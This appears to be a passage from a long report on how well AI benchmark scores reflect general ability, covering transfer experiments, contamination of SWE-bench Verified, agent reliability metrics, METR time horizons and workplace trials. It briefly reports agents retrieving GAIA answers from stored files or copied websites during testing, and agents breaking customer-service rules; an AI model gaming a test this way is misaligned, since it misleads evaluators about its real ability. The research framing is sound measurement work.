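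The data also end just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That model's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models have since improved on fluid intelligence. The size of the improvement would depend partly on which harness's score the lab used.

### What a human-level score licenses

"Human level" also depends on which humans took the test. For the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, the lab's human scores come from one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics and scored 40%, and one three-time Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90%. The lab classed the medallist as a top performer in its first version and as a domain expert in its second. On FrontierMath, the expert score of 35% is the combined result of 40 people working in teams for four and a half hours, and could have been different with more time or a different team.

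The choice of questions matters just as much. Suppose people get 70% right on both recall questions and questions that take several steps of reasoning, while a model gets 96% right on recall and 44% on reasoning. Whether the model outscores people then depends on how many of the exam's questions test recall.

| Share of recall questions | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
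| 80% | 70% | 86% |

An exam writer could therefore place this model below, at or above human level by choosing which fair questions to ask. To find out whether equal scores reflect the same abilities, researchers can compare which questions people and models with the same total get right. If the two groups consistently get different questions right, their equal totals reflect different abilities.

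A model that matches experts on an exam will probably match them on new questions of the same kind, under the same conditions, if the exam questions were not in its training data. That can be useful to someone who needs many such questions answered. But a machine can have a skill without the other abilities that usually go with it in people, as Deep Blue did with chess. Inferring those abilities from a model's exam score requires evidence from other models, such as a finding that models with higher chemistry scores are also better at noticing a cracked flask.

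Practice also complicates the comparison. The average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored about 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. Most of the people had presumably never seen puzzles in that format, while the model may have trained on many. Researchers could give volunteers a few weeks of practice on similar puzzles and then test them on new ones. If their average rose to around 90%, practice could explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 60%, the model would have a real advantage on this kind of puzzle, though it may have needed far more training than any person could do.

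## Experiments on transfer and on altered test questions

An experiment can show whether work on one skill improves another, which we can't infer just from scores that rise together. Researchers take two identical copies of a model, train one on mathematics alone, and test both on programming. If the trained copy does better, the mathematics training must be the cause. Studies of children who take up chess can't make such an exact comparison, because no two children start out the same.

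The method still shares a weakness with those studies, because its comparison group, an untouched copy of the model, gets no extra training. Much of the benefit of music lessons disappeared when the comparison group also did something new. A model trained only to predict text often rambles, or puts its answer where the marking software can't find it. Almost any practice with questions and answers fixes this, so scores can rise in many subjects even if no reasoning skill transferred.

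### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two methods of training Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which here came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right.

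| Tests (average of four) | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both improved the model's mathematics, but fine-tuning made it much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The gains on other reasoning tests came mostly from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the two trained models scored 68.6% and 65.4%. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, reinforcement learning added about 9.5 points on average and fine-tuning about 1.

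Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models. Their index divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently scored higher, but the index can be misleading because a small gain in mathematics inflates it. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B-Base, whose mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, scored 741.5, against 79.6 for the reinforcement learning version.

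Later work suggests that the fine-tuned models had not trained for long enough. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same model on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. They also saw weak transfer after one pass through the data. Over eight passes, however, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above their starting values.

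They ran the same training on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 |

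Countdown problems involve no science or programming, but their solutions often return to an earlier step after a failed attempt. Ren and colleagues think this habit of backtracking and checking is what transferred. One of their comparisons supports this explanation. When they cut the long reasoning from the mathematics solutions and kept only the final steps, the science score was 48.3%, lower than the Countdown model's.

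The transfer had limits and costs. Smaller models produced longer answers without the benefit, and the trained models complied with harmful requests more often.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another reason why fine-tuning had seemed to transfer less well than reinforcement learning in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning generates eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning had usually used one solution. When they fine-tuned a model on the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total including wrong ones, it transferred about as well. The larger set covered more of the rare solution methods, and the model used these on questions outside mathematics.

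Some of that improvement probably came from a change in how the model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions. It started at 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, which is no better than guessing. Ren and colleagues' model started at 61.8% on the same test, so their gains are better evidence that reasoning transferred.

### Which abilities improve without their own training

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

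| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Puzzle test | Logic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 12.8 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 76.6 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on. Scores on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth rose from 21% to 98% when the model trained on such puzzles, but by at most 13 points when it didn't.

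A year earlier, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same division with larger models and six subjects. Training in other subjects improved the models at mathematics, programming and science, but improving at logic, predicting a program's output, and reading tables mostly required training in those subjects themselves.

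Both groups suggest that the text models learn from first is full of mathematics, so later training of almost any kind brings out an ability that is already there. Logic puzzles are much rarer in that text. If this is right, transfer was strongest for abilities the early training already covered and weakest for unfamiliar ones, where the continuum view most depends on it.

Even the gains in mathematics may not all be transfer. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models improved at mathematics when rewards were random or were given for wrong answers. A random reward contains no information about how to reason. The effect was strong in Qwen models, which most transfer experiments use, and much weaker in other families. Ren and colleagues also saw their late gains in three other families, so the pattern can't be entirely specific to Qwen.

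The gain in the science column is weak evidence that the model learned any science from mathematics. The test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. Yang and colleagues' models started at around 10%, and training on mathematics raised the score by 9 points to 19.6%, which is still below chance.

One way to reduce this problem is to start with a model that can already answer properly. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a small model that already reasoned step by step and trained three copies on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in knowledge-heavy subjects. None improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere. It improved at programming but got worse at questions on subjects such as law, medicine and finance.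 When they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so a small positive effect is possible.

Hu and colleagues also tested 18 models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning. On average, these models gained 2.9 points in their own domains and lost 3.2 outside them, though results outside the domain ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. The models also differed in many ways besides their subject matter, so the three controlled runs are better evidence.

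Other experiments found both broader transfer and more harm. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on logic puzzles often helped with mathematics but lowered programming scores. The order of training can also matter. Yang and colleagues' science-trained model scored 38.3% on science, then fell to 25.4% after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics first and science second produced a science score of 40.8%.

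### Agents that practise on whole tasks

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which take many steps in a simulated shop, office or computer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in one environment at a time. The five environments were a web shop, a search tool, a household, a grid world and a crafting game. Agents gained 15 to 79 points in their training environment. Their average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

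Agents transferred skills much better within an environment than between environments. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised one model's score on hard shopping tasks by 60 points. Practice in one environment could also lower scores in another. After practice in the grid world, the larger model's shopping score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. People, too, transfer skills better to similar tasks than to dissimilar ones.

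*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained an agent in artificially generated environments and found that its gains shrank as the test environments became less like the training ones. On the study's own scale, the agent gained 0.56 in new examples of the kinds of environment it had practised in, but only 0.24 and 0.16 in the two most distant groups. It also gained 2.84 points on part of an outside test of tool use.

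The strongest evidence of broad transfer between kinds of work comes from Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as deciding which software subscriptions a company should cancel. None of the tasks involved software engineering. After the training, the model repaired 26.3% of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, up from 20.5% before the training.

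The trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 problems than the original did. It solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if training had made no difference. The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. Checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and programs, so this habit could plausibly transfer.

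The result calls for caution because it comes from one model and one training run, and all four researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was also trained on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It may have learned Kimi's working habits, which would make the office tasks less important to the result. Testing a copy trained only on Kimi's attempts would have helped to separate the effect of those attempts from the effect of the office tasks.

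Transfer can fail completely in a system that has had no broad training. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026), researchers trained a neural network to guide a theorem-proving program. As the network improved on one collection of problems, it got worse on the others, until the program did better on those without the network. Language models may transfer as well as they do because their broad training teaches them so much that is useful across different tasks.

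### Changing the question but not the ability

Altered questions test the narrowest kind of transfer, from one problem to another that is nearly the same. A model that can work out how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8 should also be able to do it for 13 boxes of 7. A large drop in scores on the altered questions would suggest that the model had learned the original questions more than the method. But each kind of alteration can also lower scores for some other reason.

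| Change | Example | Another reason scores might fall |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 12 boxes become 4,187 | The arithmetic is harder |
| Irrelevant clause | "Three of the boxes are red" | Readers assume that every detail matters |
| Renamed objects | Pencils become "blickets" | Strange words distract people too |
| Fresh problems | This year's exam replaces last year's | The new exam is harder |

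A drop therefore means most when people who take both versions show no such drop.

GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known study of this kind, changed details in grade-school mathematics problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists it among several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in it, shifted scores drastically. Developers have since replaced the models tested in these studies, so the results may not apply to current ones.

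More recently, the best models' average on *Humanity's First Exam* fell from about 97% to about 86% when they had to stay right across repeated runs and close variants. Random errors alone could explain this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, would get all of five versions right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), even if the variants were no harder than the original. To find out whether the changes themselves cause errors, researchers would have to compare single attempts at the original with single attempts at a variant.

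Scores on new exams are also hard to interpret. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning model scored 55.7% on the 2024 AIME contest and 38.0% on the 2025 one. The 18-point drop could mean that the older questions had leaked into its training, that the 2025 contest was harder, or it could be chance. Each year's contest has only 30 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 13 points.

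Developers can also train a model to handle the kind of alteration a test uses. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) trained a small model on exercises that each contained a definition of a made-up term or rule and a question that could be answered only from that definition. A second copy was trained for as long on the ordinary documents from which the exercises came, an active comparison group that most other studies lack. The model learned from the exercises to sort items correctly when familiar categories had invented or swapped names, but its scores fell by a few points on a set of reasoning tasks that also depend on definitions in the prompt. A model that passes a renaming test after such practice may have learned little more than how to handle renaming.

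### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, lets the system answer those questions without even near transfer. Suppose a system can solve 60% of a test's problems and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the full set. It gets the memorised ones right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, compared with 60% on new problems of the same kind.

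High scores on SWE-benchVerified could reflect skill at fixing bugs or memorized fixes, and it is hard to tell which. The benchmark consists of 500 bugs from public software projects. A system edits the code, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the bug is gone. The original fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024. Hu and colleagues report 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and later systems neared 100%.

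In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It chose these problems because models often failed them, so the rate applies only to those 138.

Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly, but never in the specific way a flawed test required, would score at most 84%. To score much higher, a system has to meet requirements that don't follow from the problem description. It might do this through luck, knowledge of the project's conventions or memory of the published fix. So as scores rose from 84% toward 100%, they became weaker evidence of skill.

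The audit does not account for the whole rise since GPT-4o. Most of the rise happened below 84%, and coding agents also improved on other tests. But the flawed tests lowered scores while memorised repairs raised them. Nobody can say how much of the gain came from better programming ability, because the size of both effects is unknown.

### Putting every task in distribution

If models do best near their training data, developers could respond by training them on nearly everything. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution". The argument for this strategy has three steps:

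1. Most of what people want from AI falls into a large but finite number of kinds of task.
2. Developers can collect data or build a practice environment for nearly all of them.
3. A model trained on all of these would be competent at most useful work, even if it generalised no further than models do now.

The experiments give some evidence that one system can combine so many skills. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of six subjects did about as well in each as models that specialised in it, and sometimes better. Xi and colleagues' agents could learn one environment after another and forget little. The second step is harder to defend, because developers have no automatic way to score many kinds of work, such as advice to a grieving client. The third step is also weaker than it sounds if "useful work" includes tasks nobody has thought of yet.

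Epoch AI replies that if little transfers, every point of improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for". In Xi and colleagues' ten training runs, agents gained an average of 46 points where they practised and 3.4 points in each of the other environments. If gains simply added up, which is optimistic, an agent would have to practise in roughly 14 other environments to improve as much as it would by training directly on the one that matters.

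The same numbers are more encouraging to someone who cares about breadth. Suppose there are 1,000 useful tasks, and training on one adds 46 points to that task and 3.4 points to each of the other 999. The total gain on the other tasks is about 3,400 points, far more than the 46 on the trained task. But this works only if small gains reach distant tasks and keep accumulating, and several of the experiments found no gain on distant tasks, or a loss. Training on Ritchie and colleagues' varied office tasks transferred better, adding 17.5 points on similar tasks and 3.5 to 9.6 on three outside tests. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also recommends training environments that contain more information and demand more planning, because agents trained in them did better in unfamiliar domains. Developers may therefore be able to get more general improvement by choosing what to train on.

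The results look more like Thomson's overlapping small abilities than like a purely deep or purely contingent world. Checking an answer or backing out of a dead end helps with many tasks, so training that strengthens these habits transfers widely, while the trick to a particular kind of puzzle doesn't transfer. If one ability were behind every score, as in a deep world, a model could not have gone from 21% to 98% on logic while its puzzle score rose by 3 points. Training on an arithmetic game also improved answers about science, which should not happen in a contingent world, where each score takes separate work.

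These experiments tested the last stage of training, mostly on small models and with a few thousand problems. Frontier developers train on far more problems, and variety at that scale might produce transfer that small experiments would miss. Developers could check this by leaving one kind of work entirely out of a large training run and measuring how much the model still improved at it.

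## Abilities that lagged while benchmark scores rose

Some abilities have lagged without anyone planning it, and they offer a rough test of whether benchmark gains carry over widely. If the gains do carry over, a weakness should shrink as models improve, even if nobody works on it. Leaving one kind of work out of a training run would be a better test, but outsiders cannot make a company do that.

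### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two AI agents each try five tasks five times and get the same average score, 60%. The first always completes three of the tasks and always fails the other two, while the second completes each task three times out of five. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a formula for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across all tasks. The first agent scores 1. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the formula measures only how repeatable the results are.

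Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Heading | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Results, steps taken and cost over five runs |
| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failures | Accuracy with reworded instructions, tool faults or new data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
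| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often failures break rules, and how badly | Share of tasks with a violation, multiplied by average severity |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6.4% of customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.038, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.962.

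Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents handle airline customers' requests, and in GAIA they do general research tasks using web browsing and files. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal but reliability only a little. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, where its accuracy is 62.8%.

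By mid-2026 the gap was closing slowly on structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones. Even the slow improvement is uncertain, because the team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest, so each task is worth nearly 4 percentage points. The tracker does not include GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, claims that the model is state of the art at professional work, but that claim does not establish whether the model would succeed at the same job twice.

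Reliability is more closely related to accuracy than these results suggest. In the tracker's combined table, the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the top one has 74.6% and 0.87. Most of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, which is 0.43 for the lowest agent and 0.84 for the highest. The differences in consistency (0.72 and 0.82) and robustness (0.92 and 0.94) are smaller.

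The predictability score also rises with accuracy, even if an agent gets no better at recognizing its own failures. The score is a form of the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and result (0 or 1). An agent that is always 100% confident therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy went from 17% to 75%, its predictability would rise from 0.17 to 0.75. Consistency is therefore better evidence of a real lag.

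An early version of the paper overstated that lag. Its formula gave 0 to any task on which an agent's results varied between attempts, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The team has since corrected the error. It also found that agents could get GAIA's answers during the test, from a stored file or from websites that hosted copies, and blocked the routes it found.

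### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set of mostly software tasks, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

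On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. It is tempting to conclude that the model was powerful but unreliable. But a gap of this size can come from the shape of the curve alone. In simplified form, the curve is:

odds of success = (H / t)^k

Here H is the 50% horizon, t is the task's length, and k is the steepness of the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^k = 4, which gives a k of about 0.58. Doubling a task's length then cuts the odds of success by a third. The table extends the calculation to other success rates and to a curve twice as steep with the same 50% horizon.

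| Success rate | Odds | Horizon on this curve | Horizon if k were twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 seconds | 6 minutes |

The 99% row is not a reliable estimate, since it extends the curve far beyond what METR's tasks can check. But the table shows that any gently sloping curve produces large gaps between horizons. If a new model moved the whole curve to the right, both horizons would grow by the same factor. Doubling them would give 9 hours 38 minutes and 54 minutes. The difference in minutes would also double, even though the model would be better at every length of task. The ratio between the horizons is a better sign than the difference of whether the stricter one is lagging.

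A gentle slope can also reflect two different situations. An 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks could come from a model that always completes the same four tasks out of five, or from one that completes each task on four attempts out of five. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure, the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. The first model fails because some 27-minute tasks are too hard for it, not because it is erratic.

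Tasks that take people the same amount of time differ in what they require. The ADeLe Team, which rates test questions by how much they demand of 18 abilities, found that the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether models succeed. But the team argues that a single dimension predicts much less than a full profile of those demands. Its profiles predicted success on unfamiliar kinds of task with an average AUC of about 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing, though all 15 models it tested date from before its March 2025 preprint.

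METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the same month that the stricter 80% horizon was doubling roughly every four months. We can't yet tell whether the 80% horizon is catching up with the 50% one, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

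### Puzzles that young children can solve

In early 2026, AI models had a lot of trouble with sight, as Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 picture puzzles based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, such as following one line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, although it had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

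Eighty children aged 3, 6, 10 or 12 tried a set of 20 puzzles. Most of the AI models given the same puzzles did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four puzzles. All the children came from a single school population, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of a model's "age".

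Larger models did not do much better. In the openly available Qwen3VL family, scores rose from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion. Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn pictures into words. A person can follow a line by eye, but a model may describe the line as going left, then down, then around, and can continue along the wrong line at any crossing.

If words are the obstacle, systems that answer by drawing might do better. Chen and colleagues tested image generators on 280 of the puzzles. The best one solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. These results aren't directly comparable with the others, and image generators may have faults of their own, but the results give that explanation little support.

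Later in 2026 the gap appeared to shrink quickly. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which would put it about 8 points below the adults. The figure comes from the developer, and the model could run Python code during the test. With code, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or convert a maze into a grid and solve it with a search program. A score achieved this way reflects programming skill as well as sight.

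Training may also have helped. Moonshot researchers helped create BabyVision, and the BabyVision team built 1,400 training puzzles in the same way as the test. This doesn't show that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on them. It would help to test the model without code on kinds of visual puzzles that appeared after its release.

The gap in clock reading is also closing, though the best model in the *AI Index Report 2026* still misread about half the clocks.

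### Learning after training

Hendrycks and colleagues' profile shows most clearly how unevenly abilities have grown. These are all ten scores, each out of 10:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
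| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The lag in memory storage bears most directly on general intelligence, because a system that cannot keep what it learns has to start each job without what it learned on earlier ones. The table ends with GPT-5, and newer models may score above 0. The ADeLe Team also objects that profiles like this one are poor predictors of how a model will do on a new task.

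Many developers would say that the zero no longer matters much, because a model can write notes, search old files and reread them. People rely on notebooks and calendars too, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with the harness that preserved its memory, which supports this objection. For a game that people finish in minutes, better record-keeping made up for nearly all of the shortfall.

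Longer jobs are harder to handle this way. Suppose an agent produces 50,000 tokens of work a day and can consult a million tokens at once. If it rereads everything each morning, it will have read 9.5 million tokens by the start of day 20, ten times as much as it has written. By the end of that day the record reaches the million-token limit, and the agent has to summarise it or search it. It may then leave out a detail that turns out to matter later.

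Notes are also better at storing facts than skills. A new radiologist gradually learns to notice faint shadows on a scan, but could not pass on that skill by writing it down. Developers can get a similar effect by retraining a model on its recent work, but someone then has to choose the examples and check that the model hasn't lost other abilities. A fair test would compare agents, using their usual notes and tools, with people over several weeks in an unfamiliar job. If the agents improved as much as the people, it would matter little where they stored what they learned.

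### When larger models or longer reasoning did worse

In a few cases, scores have fallen as models grew, which researchers call inverse scaling. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to submit tasks with this pattern, and the organisers chose eleven. One asked models to judge whether taking a bet was a good decision. Taking a bet that wins $100 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses $50 is a good decision even if the person loses, because the bet gains $85 on average. But the prompt first showed examples in which good bets had won and bad ones had lost. Larger models picked up this misleading pattern more readily, so they judged the bet by its result.

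Most of these declines did not continue in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested still larger models on the eleven tasks and found that performance kept falling with size on only four. GPT-4 reversed the decline on the betting task. One likely explanation is that small models guess, middle-sized ones learn a shortcut that is wrong for the task, and large ones can do the task itself. Scores that fall as models grow may therefore rise again at larger sizes.

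Longer reasoning can also make models perform worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) found that some models did worse on simple counting questions with irrelevant details when they reasoned for longer. A newer drop, in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, probably had more to do with lost memory than with reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra scored about half as much at low reasoning effort as with effort set to none, but the drop disappeared with the harness that preserved its reasoning.

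Consistency still lagged in mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. On GAIA, some of the newest models had also become worse at giving higher confidence to their successful attempts than to their failures.

### One cause or a changing list

These lags might share a cause, and missing memory is the best candidate because it could also explain some of the inconsistency. Someone who repeats a task remembers what went wrong and settles on a method, while an agent that starts afresh may take a different approach each time. Researchers could test this by letting agents keep notes from earlier runs of a task. If consistency rose sharply over the next runs, the lags in memory and consistency would be partly the same problem. But missing memory does not explain why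 a model miscounts blocks in a picture it has been given.

The other possibility is that developers improve the abilities they measure and train for, and other abilities lag until developers target them too. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this explains why, within reliability, calibration (the match between confidence and success rates) and safety improved noticeably while consistency did not. The timing of the other changes also fits. Scores on picture puzzles and clocks rose by tens of points within about a year of the tests' release, while reliability on GAIA barely moved. If one missing ability caused all these weaknesses, we would expect them to shrink together.

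The way people find weaknesses makes this hard to judge. Researchers publish a test because current models do badly on it, and the low scores then give developers a reason to train for it. A steady supply of new failures therefore shows little about how many remain. Suppose models fail at 200 simple tasks and developers fix half of the remaining ones each year. If critics publicise ten new failures every year, their list will be as long in the third year as in the first, although only 25 weaknesses will be left at the end of it. People could also underestimate how many weaknesses remain. If developers fix only the ten that critics publicise each year, every famous failure will disappear, but 170 of the 200 will remain after three years.

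Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten human abilities is less open to this bias because it was not based on AI failures. GPT-4 scored 0 on four of the ten, and two years later GPT-5 scored higher on three of those four. Memory storage, the exception, is also the only one of the four that developers cannot fix just by adding examples to the training data, because the test uses information that the model first receives after training.

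## Benchmark scores and results in real work

An AI model can fail at real work for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Suppose an architecture firm asks a model for a floor plan, and nothing gets built. The model may have been unable to draw walls to scale. It may have drawn them well but put the bedroom beside a noisy lift because nobody had mentioned the lift. Or the plan may have been excellent but delayed for two months by a permit. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask how a human expert hired that morning would have done.

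| Cause of the gap | How the new expert would do | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Succeed | A better model |
| Missing context | Struggle at first, then ask questions and learn | Access to files and colleagues, or a model that learns on the job |
| Bottleneck in the organisation | Do good work that also waits | A change in the organisation |

Only a missing ability counts directly against the continuum view, but missing context can amount to a missing ability. The expert would know about the lift after a week, while a model might have to be told about it every time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, the test had produced little evidence that they learned from experience.

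### Programmers and software companies

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This error is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains from AI.

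METR began a larger trial later that year, with 57 developers and newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence that the tools had become more useful.

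*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time Claude Opus 4.6 was available. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging.

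| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines of code | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |

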